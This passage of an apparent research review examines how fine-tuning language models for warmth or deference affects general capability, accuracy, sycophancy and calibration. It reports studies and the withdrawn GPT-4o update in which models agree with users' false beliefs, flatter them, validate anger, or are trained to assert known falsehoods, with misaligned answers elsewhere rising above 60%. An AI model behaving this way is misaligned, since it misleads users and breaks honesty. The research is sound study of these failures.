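A small divergence on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a small divergence on others. Ideally, a developer would also measure divergence on text covering everything the model could do before fine-tuning, but the original training data is rarely public. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that the model can generate substitute text. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated passages resembling its original training data, such as the title of a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and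 some Python code.

They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising KL divergence on these passages. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. They used the divergence to prevent forgetting, not to predict it, but a developer could also record it as a warning sign of forgetting.

### The learning rate

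The comparisons with reinforcement learning may have been unfair to supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that a small learning rate removes much of the general loss from supervised fine-tuning while keeping similar gains on the target subject. Neither a small learning rate nor any other method they tried, including LoRA, removed all of the loss in every case.

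*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the worst case in *Retaining by Doing*, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 38.5 points on other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on MMLU questions. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched the MMLU score of reinforcement learning with essentially no loss on other tasks.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. They compared the settings that scored best on tool use with gentler settings, which had a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size (the number of examples behind each update). The gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, or about one correct answer on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 more points on older abilities. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the run that lost more of the older abilities.

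Even with a good learning rate, the source of the training text could still matter. On questions from the American bar exam, the best supervised run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities, while a method that trains on the model's own current answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On the other two tasks, the two methods were about equally good once Joshi and colleagues had tuned both.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the effect of the learning rate. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on assistant dialogues from Anthropic. Training on these dialogues is closer to a deference edit than training on chemistry is, though the aim was to teach general assistant behaviour. Among copies that fitted the dialogues equally well, those trained at higher rates had lost more general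 ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's.

Larger steps change the model's representations more for the same improvement on the training data, because doubling a step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the improvement. Suppose a small step improves the training loss by 1 unit and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as large improves the loss by 1.6 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Improving the loss by 8 units then takes eight small steps, which rotate the representations by 8 degrees in total, or five large ones, which rotate them by 10.

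Marek and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed, and that the benefit of lowering the rate eventually stops growing. The extra steps matter little for a deference edit with a few thousand examples, since training takes little compute.

A low learning rate can also look worse if training stops too soon. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without assistant training, to reason. After one pass through the data, its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at one learning rate and to 40.5% at a fifth of that rate. The lower-rate copy had also learned less maths, so it may have been partway through a change that the other copy had nearly finished. A second pass brought its maths score close to the other copy's but raised its instruction-following score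 only to 41.6%. Cho and colleagues also found that the effect of the learning rate depends on the model and the new task, and they don't propose a rate that is safe for all models.

### The starting model

Models trained on more data relative to their size may lose more capability when fine-tuned. Marek and colleagues trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, provided the fine-tuning penalised changes to its old predictions. A model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity, so it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English.

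Rofin and colleagues link forgetting to sharpness, which measures how quickly the training loss rises when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a model's original training, which leaves the model sharper and more prone to forgetting.

Sharpness seems more relevant to deference edits than capacity does. Learning to stand firm requires much less new information than learning Spanish, so it probably won't exceed a model's capacity. But a sharp model could lose ability after even a small change to its weights.

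### Distance and trajectory lock-in

*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) reports that developers can't predict the loss by measuring how far the weights have moved, because models that have moved equally far can differ in how much general ability they have lost. Distance doesn't account for direction, and changes in some directions affect a model much more than equally large changes in others.

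The same work describes a pattern it calls trajectory lock-in. If performance on the new task is plotted against performance on everything else, the checkpoints from a training run trace a path of improvement on the first and decline on the second. Different runs follow the same path when the training conditions stay fixed. Many techniques meant to protect the model only slow its movement along that path.

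Such a technique can look effective after 500 steps only because the model has learned less of the new task. If training continued until the model had learned the task equally well, it would lose just as much ability. To reduce the loss for the same amount of learning, training has to move the weights in directions to which the model is less sensitive. Lowering the learning rate may do this. In Rofin and colleagues' experiments, copies trained at a low rate kept more ability than copies trained at a high rate that had learned the dialogues equally well.

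Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that didn't require testing old abilities. They tracked the loss on the training data and several measures of how far the weights had moved. None of these differed noticeably between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't.

Joshi and colleagues measured nine categories of pre-existing ability and used the chemistry runs to look for three that could stand in for all nine. They chose a maths test, a test of refusing harmful requests, and MMLU. On both of the other tasks, these three identified the same best settings as the full set.

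Multiple-choice tests alone would have missed most of the loss, which appeared where the model had to write out its answer. The refusal test may also need replacing for a deference edit, since changing refusals could be part of the edit's purpose.

### The training objective

The objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training tries to minimise. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives using the same LoRA settings and learning rate. The six included supervised fine-tuning with and without a KL penalty, DPO, ORPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for chosen responses over rejected ones. In inoculation prompting, half of the training prompts explicitly ask for some bad behaviour, so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it.

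The training objective clearly affected how well Llama-3.1-8B learned school maths. After 800,000 tokens of training, the copy trained with inoculation prompting scored 73.5% on GSM8K and the copy trained with ORPO scored 60.0%. Both copies were trained on GSM8K, so the gap reflects how much maths they learned and doesn't measure forgetting. Most of the objectives had little effect on tests of truthfulness, emotional understanding and bias, which were not part of the training.

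The clearest side effect was a change in the model's disposition. After 400,000 tokens or more, copies trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers typical of manipulative or narcissistic people. Copies trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. This difference between the objectives would not have appeared in a short run.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The training data differed slightly, because the preference methods also received examples of unsafe responses to reject. The single learning rate also probably suited some objectives better than others, which could explain part of ORPO's low maths score.

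### What researchers have tested on deference edits

Of the possible predictors, the source of the training text has the most direct evidence, which comes from runs in which Irpan and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues trained models on another model's answers. Zheng and colleagues also compared this kind of training with reinforcement learning. That comparison is the best evidence on the effect of the training objective, although the training text also differed between the two methods.

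The evidence on the learning rate is indirect and comes mainly from the gap between the Qwen and Llama models in the 2024 sycophancy experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues. Nobody has published a study that varies only the learning rate of a deference edit and measures general capability at each setting.

The evidence that KL divergence, weight distance, trajectory lock-in, spare capacity and sharpness predict the size of the loss comes from kinds of training other than deference and obedience fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues used a KL penalty but ran no general benchmark, so their work doesn't supply the missing evidence.

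KL divergence may also be a poor predictor of the losses most specific to deference. If it is measured on prompts where the user merely insists, a fine-tuned copy that never changes its answer could have the same divergence from the original as one that still changes its answer when given evidence.

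## Can benchmark scores hold while answers get worse?

Fine-tuning can make a model's everyday answers less accurate while leaving its benchmark scores almost unchanged. The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chat models to write more warmly. The models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly held, but their error rate on conversational questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. Although the training taught friendliness rather than deference, the models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

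### The warmth experiment

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues picked 1,617 of them, balanced across factual questions, advice, coding and other requests. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to add empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping every fact. They then compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts were unchanged.

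They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B with LoRA at rank 8, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which they describe as full fine-tuning. To track warmth, they measured how much more probable a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". This score rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point.

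The main test had 500 questions each on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), plus 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. When users stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points.

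Some of the wrong answers suggest that the model still had the relevant knowledge. In one example, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without US involvement, then added that the US played a significant role in it.

The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But MMLU was a poor guide to which model had become less accurate in conversation. On plain questions, Llama-8B's errors rose by only 0.25 points, while Mistral-Small's rose by 15.1 points even though its MMLU score stayed about the same. A developer who relied on MMLU would have rejected Llama-8B and released Mistral-Small.

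Some of the contrast between the benchmarks and the conversations may come from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the benchmarks at a temperature of 0.2 and the conversational questions at 0.8. At a low temperature, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so its score can hold even if the right answer has become much less probable. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and an edit lowers the probability of the right one from 90% to 70%. Accuracy on such questions would fall by about 1 point at 0.2 and by about 20 points at 0.8. Running MMLU at 0.8 would show how much temperature affects the score.

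### How large was the effect?

The abstract of the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43. The detailed results cover five models in nine situations, such as an angry user or a high-stakes question, each with and without a false belief stated by the user. The average is lower because the increase reached 10 points in only about a third of these 90 combinations, most of them involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The increases ranged from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and the largest came from Qwen-32B when a sad user stated a false belief.

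The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases, not the typical one. The university's announcement, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), gave the loss as "up to 30%", which at least presents the figure as an upper limit. The journal version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, had the same averages and a more cautious title, but its abstract kept the range of 10 to 30 points.

Refusals may have inflated the effect on one benchmark, MedQA, where Ibrahim and colleagues left them out of the error count. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm version refused only 50. If the warm model answered badly where the original had refused, its error rate would rise without any loss of ability. This could explain at most about four percentage points of the increase.

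### The cold-style control

To test whether fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained copies of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold copies' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and situation. The cold copies made fewer errors than the warm copies throughout.

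This is good evidence that the warm style caused some of the damage in those three models, but the cold copies are not neutral controls. In the preprint's results, the cold Qwen-32B stayed within about 1.3 points of the original, but the cold Llama-70B was 4 to 8 points more accurate than its original. Concise, direct answers may score better, so the comparison could overstate the harm from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because the cold training was unstable at the higher rate.

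### Is it warmth or the conversations?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations causes much of the damage, whatever their tone. They prepared a larger set of 15,870 conversations and used LoRA to train three copies each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1: one on ChatGPT's original replies, one on warm rewrites, and one on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject.

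The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on the original replies, followed by the changes after training on the warm ones.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 | −14 / +2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 | +1 / −3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 | −27 / −23 |

On the three knowledge tests, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. If Shi and colleagues had trained only the warm copies, they could easily have attributed the whole loss to warmth.

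However, Shi and colleagues' reply used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues had asked for free-text answers and found most of the losses in those answers. Warmth could therefore have made the models' conversational answers worse without affecting the scores in the reply.

The reply also provides little evidence about agreement with false beliefs, because its sycophancy test covers opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Llama-3.1-8B already chose the user's opinion 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so training it for warmth could hardly have raised that rate.

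The comparison also mixes the effect of warmth with the effect of rewriting, because the warm copies learned from rewritten versions of ChatGPT's old replies, while the copies without added warmth learned from the old replies unchanged. Irpan and colleagues found that imitating an older model's answers can do serious damage by itself, and rewriting may have repaired some of the old replies' faults. The cold replies in the original study were also rewritten, which might be why they did so little harm.

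The reply's models also trained on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, at twice the learning rate and twice the LoRA rank. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold copy of this model, their smallest, so they can't rule out that fine-tuning in general harmed it. Shi and colleagues can't say whether ordinary ShareGPT replies would harm a model with 32 or 70 billion parameters. Both explanations could be right, each for different models and amounts of training.

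The GSM8K results are the least reliable part of the reply. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.0% under a prompt that asked for direct and concise answers. A long prompt asking for warmth raised the score to 64.6% without any training. Because the score depends so much on the prompt, the test may be measuring how much of its working the model writes out.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives the original claim some support. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, many of them from the benchmarks' own training sets. When the replies in these examples were warm, scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points. But the models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true. Copies whose tone depended on the subject scored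 7 to 29 points higher on MASK than the warm copies.

This resembles the pattern in the warmth study, with steady benchmark scores and less honest answers. It isn't conclusive, because MASK has only 125 questions and some of the other copies' training data taught them to correct users firmly. And in the experiment with 15,870 conversations, the warm copies scored higher on MASK than the copies trained on the original replies.

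Shi and colleagues also added an emotional sentence to TriviaQA questions, which lowered accuracy by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm copy from the second experiment. The warmth study found a much larger difference when users were sad.

### An experiment that would decide it

The missing control is a copy trained on neutral rewrites, in which GPT-4o rephrases each reply without changing its tone. A decisive experiment would train four copies of each model on the same conversations, one with the original replies and one each with neutral, warm and cold rewrites. Comparing the neutral copy with the one trained on the original replies would also measure the harm from imitating old text.

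The experiment should include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-32B, each fine-tuned on 1,617 and on 15,870 conversations, with several random seeds. Each copy should answer the same questions in free text and as multiple choice, at the same temperature. If Ibrahim and colleagues are right, the warm copies' error rate should be about seven points higher than the neutral copies' in free text, with little difference in multiple choice. If Shi and colleagues are right, warm and neutral copies should do about equally badly, and both should get worse with more conversations.

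The original 1,625 questions would be enough, because at a flip rate of 15% they give an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point difference between two copies. A first step that needs no new training would be to put those questions, in free text, to the copies that Shi and colleagues have already trained on ChatGPT's original replies. If those copies do as badly as the warm ones, the case that warmth causes the worse answers becomes much weaker.

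### Ability, willingness and execution

A broader set of tests could show what kind of change an edit has caused. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. "Can" covers what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts and reasoning. "Will" covers what it does by default, including whether it attempts a task and how much detail it gives. "How" covers whether it carries out a task properly, for example by following instructions, using the required format and staying consistent over several turns.

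They fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data, which is a different kind of edit from a change to deference. One result shows how misleading a short list of benchmarks can be. After legal training, Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction-following. Its scores on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%. (CapTrack gives changes relative to the original score, not in percentage points.)

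The table shows some of the largest losses after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Group | What fell | Family | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Multilingual performance | Llama | −29.4% |
| Will | Attempting tasks with missing information | Gemma | −54.9% |
| Will | Length of answers | Gemma | −39.3% |
| How | Consistency over several turns | Llama | −16.6% |
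| How | Following instructions | Llama | −13.5% |

Some of these changes may not be losses. A shorter answer can be better, and a model that declines a task with missing information may be doing the right thing. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be trade-offs that depend on the application, but still count them as forgetting in their averages. A developer should look at each result separately.

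In a comparison with matched data, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score across all the tests by 12.7%, while DPO, a form of preference training, lowered it by 2.7%. If the same holds for deference edits, developers who use preference training may see fewer of these side effects.

The multi-turn tests are especially relevant to a deference edit, because users usually object after the model's first answer. But CapTrack has no category for yielding to an objection, so a developer would have to add one, ideally with Ma and colleagues' separate measures of resisting pressure and accepting evidence.

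### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

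In CapTrack's terms, these are mostly changes in what the model will do. MMLU and GSM8K can't detect them, so a developer has to test the model in conversations where the user is upset, mistaken or about to do something unwise.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Users can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant, but they may not find out until much later that it was wrong, so training on this feedback could make a model more agreeable without anyone intending it.

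The update was much broader than a deference edit. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its process, which includes supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses. We therefore can't tell from this case how much harm a narrow edit would do.

### Training a model to state falsehoods

A sycophantic model often has to contradict its own knowledge, and training it to do this could have side effects. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a related edit in *Knowingly Wrong*, using LoRA to train Qwen3.6-27B to assert a single false claim, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union. For each claim, they trained a control copy on the same questions but with the true fact.

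They measured general capability for two claims, the one about Britain and another about a German cannabis law. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the copies trained on false claims scored 5 to 8 points below the controls.

IFEval has 541 prompts. If 15% of the results changed between pass and fail, a difference of five points would be about three standard errors, so the losses in these copies are probably real. But each claim had only one training run, so another seed might give a different result. Part of the total loss came from fine-tuning in general, because the control copies also did somewhat worse than the original model.

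The change in the model's other behaviour was more serious. In a separate set of runs, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on wrong answers to maths problems, with nothing openly harmful in the data. As they made the answers more extreme, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of general capability.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that misalignment depended on how the training data presented a false claim. They generated one version of the data with a model told to give false answers and never admit it, and another with a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. Training on the second version caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 claims. They suggest that the harm comes from training a model to assert something it still represents internally as false.

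Sycophancy training may create the same conflict, but they didn't test this. The comparison is also inexact, because a sycophantic model makes a false claim only when the user makes it first, while their models made the claim unprompted. Their results still give developers a reason to test instruction-following and unrelated behaviour after a deference edit, even if MMLU scores haven't changed.

### Lost capability or trained behaviour?

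A wrong answer under pressure is evidence of lost capability only if the edited model can no longer give the right answer in easier conditions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers, and the models then gave wrong answers in free text. But when the same questions came with six options, the models often still assigned more probability to the true answer than to the false ones, so they had kept at least some of the knowledge and learned not to use it.

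The warmth study allows a rougher version of this check. The table gives the five models' average percentage accuracy, calculated from the preprint's detailed results.

| What the user writes | Original models | Warm models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 81.3 | 74.6 |
| The question and a false belief | 76.5 | 67.9 |
| The question and a sad remark | 80.7 | 69.4 |
| The question, a sad remark and a false belief | 75.8 | 61.1 |

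When users added a sad remark, the original models' scores barely changed, but the warm models' scores fell by about 5 points. The warm models did better without the remark, which contains no information about the answer, so missing knowledge can't explain the extra errors. When users added both the remark and a false belief, the warm models' scores fell by 13.5 points. These errors are largely behavioural, because they depend on what users say about themselves and not on how hard the question is.

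But the warm models were also about 7 points less accurate when the user wrote only the question. That is nearly half the total gap in the bottom row, and sycophancy can't explain it, because the user hadn't stated any view. Lost knowledge, vaguer answers or a greater tendency to repeat popular myths could explain it. The steady MMLU scores don't show which explanation is right, because MMLU contains different questions.

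A prompt can lower a model's accuracy without erasing anything from its weights. When Ibrahim and colleagues prompted the original Qwen-32B to be warm, its accuracy on plain questions fell by 4.1 points, compared with 9.7 after fine-tuning. So a change in style can produce a substantial part of Qwen's loss while leaving its abilities intact. The same instruction made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate, so this explanation doesn't apply to that model.

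Some answers that change under pressure were never knowledge in the first place. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then told them that their verdicts were wrong. The models dropped a right verdict in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. (Those flips imply a loss of about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall in accuracy of 6.3, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

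The models' accuracy before the challenge averaged 60.4%, and guessing would have given 50%. If they answered some questions reliably and guessed on the rest, they answered only about 21% reliably and guessed correctly on another 40%. Many of the correct verdicts they dropped were probably lucky guesses, and dropping those lowers the score without any loss of knowledge.

A developer could classify the errors after a deference edit by taking questions the original model always answers correctly and asking the edited model each one in several ways.

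| Result for the edited model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right when the user only asks, wrong when the user insists | Trained behaviour |
| Wrong in free text, right as multiple choice or when the prompt asks for accuracy | Changed default, though recall may be weaker |
| Wrong in every form | Lost capability, or knowledge that ordinary prompts no longer reach |
| Right when the user insists, but keeps a wrong answer when shown evidence | Excessive firmness, or a lost ability to use evidence |

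Multiple-choice scores need care here because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it and a guess is sometimes right. Repeating each question with the options in a different order would remove most lucky guesses. For the third row, briefly training the model on unrelated questions might help show whether it still has the knowledge. If the old answers come back, the model still had it, as in Palit and colleagues' experiment with biographies.

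For the last row, the developer could show the edited model a conversation between two other people and ask whether the objection contains good evidence. If the model judges this correctly but ignores the same evidence in its own conversations, it has learned a bad habit. If it can no longer judge this correctly, it has lost a capability, even if it still remembers every fact.

The distinction affects how a developer would repair the model, because better instructions may be enough to correct a behaviour but can't restore missing knowledge. In Shi and colleagues' tests on the original Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt that put accuracy before tone raised the MASK score from 50.4% to 84.8% without any training, but the model still chose the user's opinion 77% of the time under the same prompt. Some trained behaviour is therefore almost as hard to correct with instructions as a real loss of capability.

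## Does the model's confidence stay calibrated?

Researchers have not yet shown that training a model to be sycophantic damages its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports the most direct test, which found a change small enough to be due to chance. Stronger evidence shows that pressure from users makes confidence less reliable, even in unmodified models.

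Suppose a company asks its staff to check every answer that a model gives with less than 80% confidence. If a deference edit raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers, staff will check fewer of them, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Developers rarely publish the calibration figures that would reveal this. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

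### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right. It gives the other half with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in the first half and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If an edit raises confidence in the first half to 0.95 without changing any answers, overall accuracy stays at 70% but the ECE rises to 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075.

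A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of zero in this example, but its confidence wouldn't help identify which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report two other measures. The first is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the original model in the example scores 0.205, slightly better than the 0.21 of the model that always gives 0.7.

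AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, AUROC is 0.62 both before and after the edit, because raising every 0.9 to 0.95 doesn't change the order of the answers.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

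A model's confidence can mean several things. One is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. Another is stated confidence, such as "I'm 80% sure", which the model writes when asked how sure it is. A third, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false.

An edit could change one of these and not the others. A model might learn to write "definitely" more often while its token probabilities stay the same. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, users see only the text, so a test of token probabilities could miss the change that affects users most.

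### Why rewarding agreement might do damage

A reward for agreement pays the same whether the user is right or wrong. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the fully trained model gives a response y the probability

q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(reward/β)

where p(y) is its original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. The correctness of the response appears nowhere in this formula except through p(y). With a large reward or a weak penalty, the model will confidently endorse claims that it previously considered unlikely.

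Ordinary preference training may also reward confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model learns to put nearly all its probability on the preferred response and becomes overconfident on factual questions too.

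Earlier studies disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found a higher ECE in every assistant model it tested than in the corresponding base model. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributed the harm mainly to supervised instruction training. It found that LoRA reduced the harm and that later reinforcement learning added little to it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning can make confidence less reliable. A higher ECE after sycophancy training is therefore not enough to show that sycophancy caused the increase.

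Making a model less deferential could also harm its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's, and that their confidence in the user's answers is better calibrated. If deference were the main influence on confidence, models should be more confident in the user's answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models were too sure of their first answers but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An edit that corrects the second error might make the first one worse.

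### The sycophancy experiment

Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 3,000 trivia questions. In each one, a user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model agrees. A program gave the model 1 point for agreeing, took away 1 point for disagreeing and gave 0.2 points for anything else. Sahoo also trained a neutral control on the same questions with their correct answers. Both trained models and the original Qwen3-8B then answered 1,000 MMLU questions in five subjects, without any suggestion from a user. Sahoo measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose.

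The last column of the table shows the ECE after recalibration, measured on 800 of the questions.

| Model | ECE (95% interval) | Error in the worst bin | Accuracy | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 0.199 | 55.6% | 0.060 |
| Neutral control | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 0.213 | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Sycophantic | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 0.223 | 54.9% | 0.042 |

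These results don't support the word "collapse" in the title. ECE rose by 0.006, and if the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 38% of the time (p = 0.38). Sahoo acknowledges the change isn't statistically significant but describes it as a consistent trend towards worse calibration. The order of three nearly equal scores is weak evidence of a trend when there is only one training run per condition.

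The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect either. Each interval is about 0.05 wide. If the scores came from unrelated samples, the true change in calibration error could range from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.04. A rise of 0.04 would increase the original model's error by about 40%. All the models answered the same questions, so a paired test could have narrowed this range.

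Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute to agreement, because Sahoo added a second reward of up to 0.5 points for words such as "definitely" and "absolutely". This reward could cause overconfidence without any sycophancy. The control was also trained differently from the sycophantic model, with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, twice the learning rate, and about 94 updates instead of 750.

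It is also unclear how sycophantic the model became, because Sahoo didn't report how often it agreed with users after training. The scoring program may have rewarded some of the wrong replies. In one example from before training, the user suggests "Keanu Reaves" as the painter of two works, and the model replies that Keanu Reeves is an actor and proposes Edgar Degas. Sahoo writes that corrections like this lose a point, but the quoted part of the reply would earn 0.2 points because it contains none of the words the program counts as disagreement. If the user had spelled the name correctly, the reply would have contained the suggested answer and earned a full point for agreeing.

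Sahoo suggests the effect was small because Qwen3-8B resists sycophancy. Before training, it corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations. The KL penalty may also have limited the effect. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that a strong enough penalty keeps a model's calibration close to that of a well-calibrated original. But Sahoo's penalty was weak compared with the reward. With β at 0.1, the 2-point reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing would eventually multiply the odds of agreement by e^20, or nearly 500 million. If the penalty mattered, it probably slowed the change during a short training run.

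The choice of test is at least as likely an explanation. The training changed how the model replies when a user suggests an answer, but the test involved no user suggestions or written replies.

### Can recalibration repair it?

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence after training without changing its weights. In the earlier worked example, answers with a confidence of 0.95 were right only 80% of the time. A developer who noticed this could report 0.8 instead, which would bring the ECE to zero. This works only if the confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

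Sahoo used a more flexible method called matrix scaling:

new probabilities = softmax(W log p + b)

Here p holds the model's probabilities for the four options, W is a 4 by 4 matrix, b is a list of four numbers, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Sahoo fitted the 20 numbers in W and b on 200 questions and tested them on the other 800. The method can also correct a bias towards one answer letter, so it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points.

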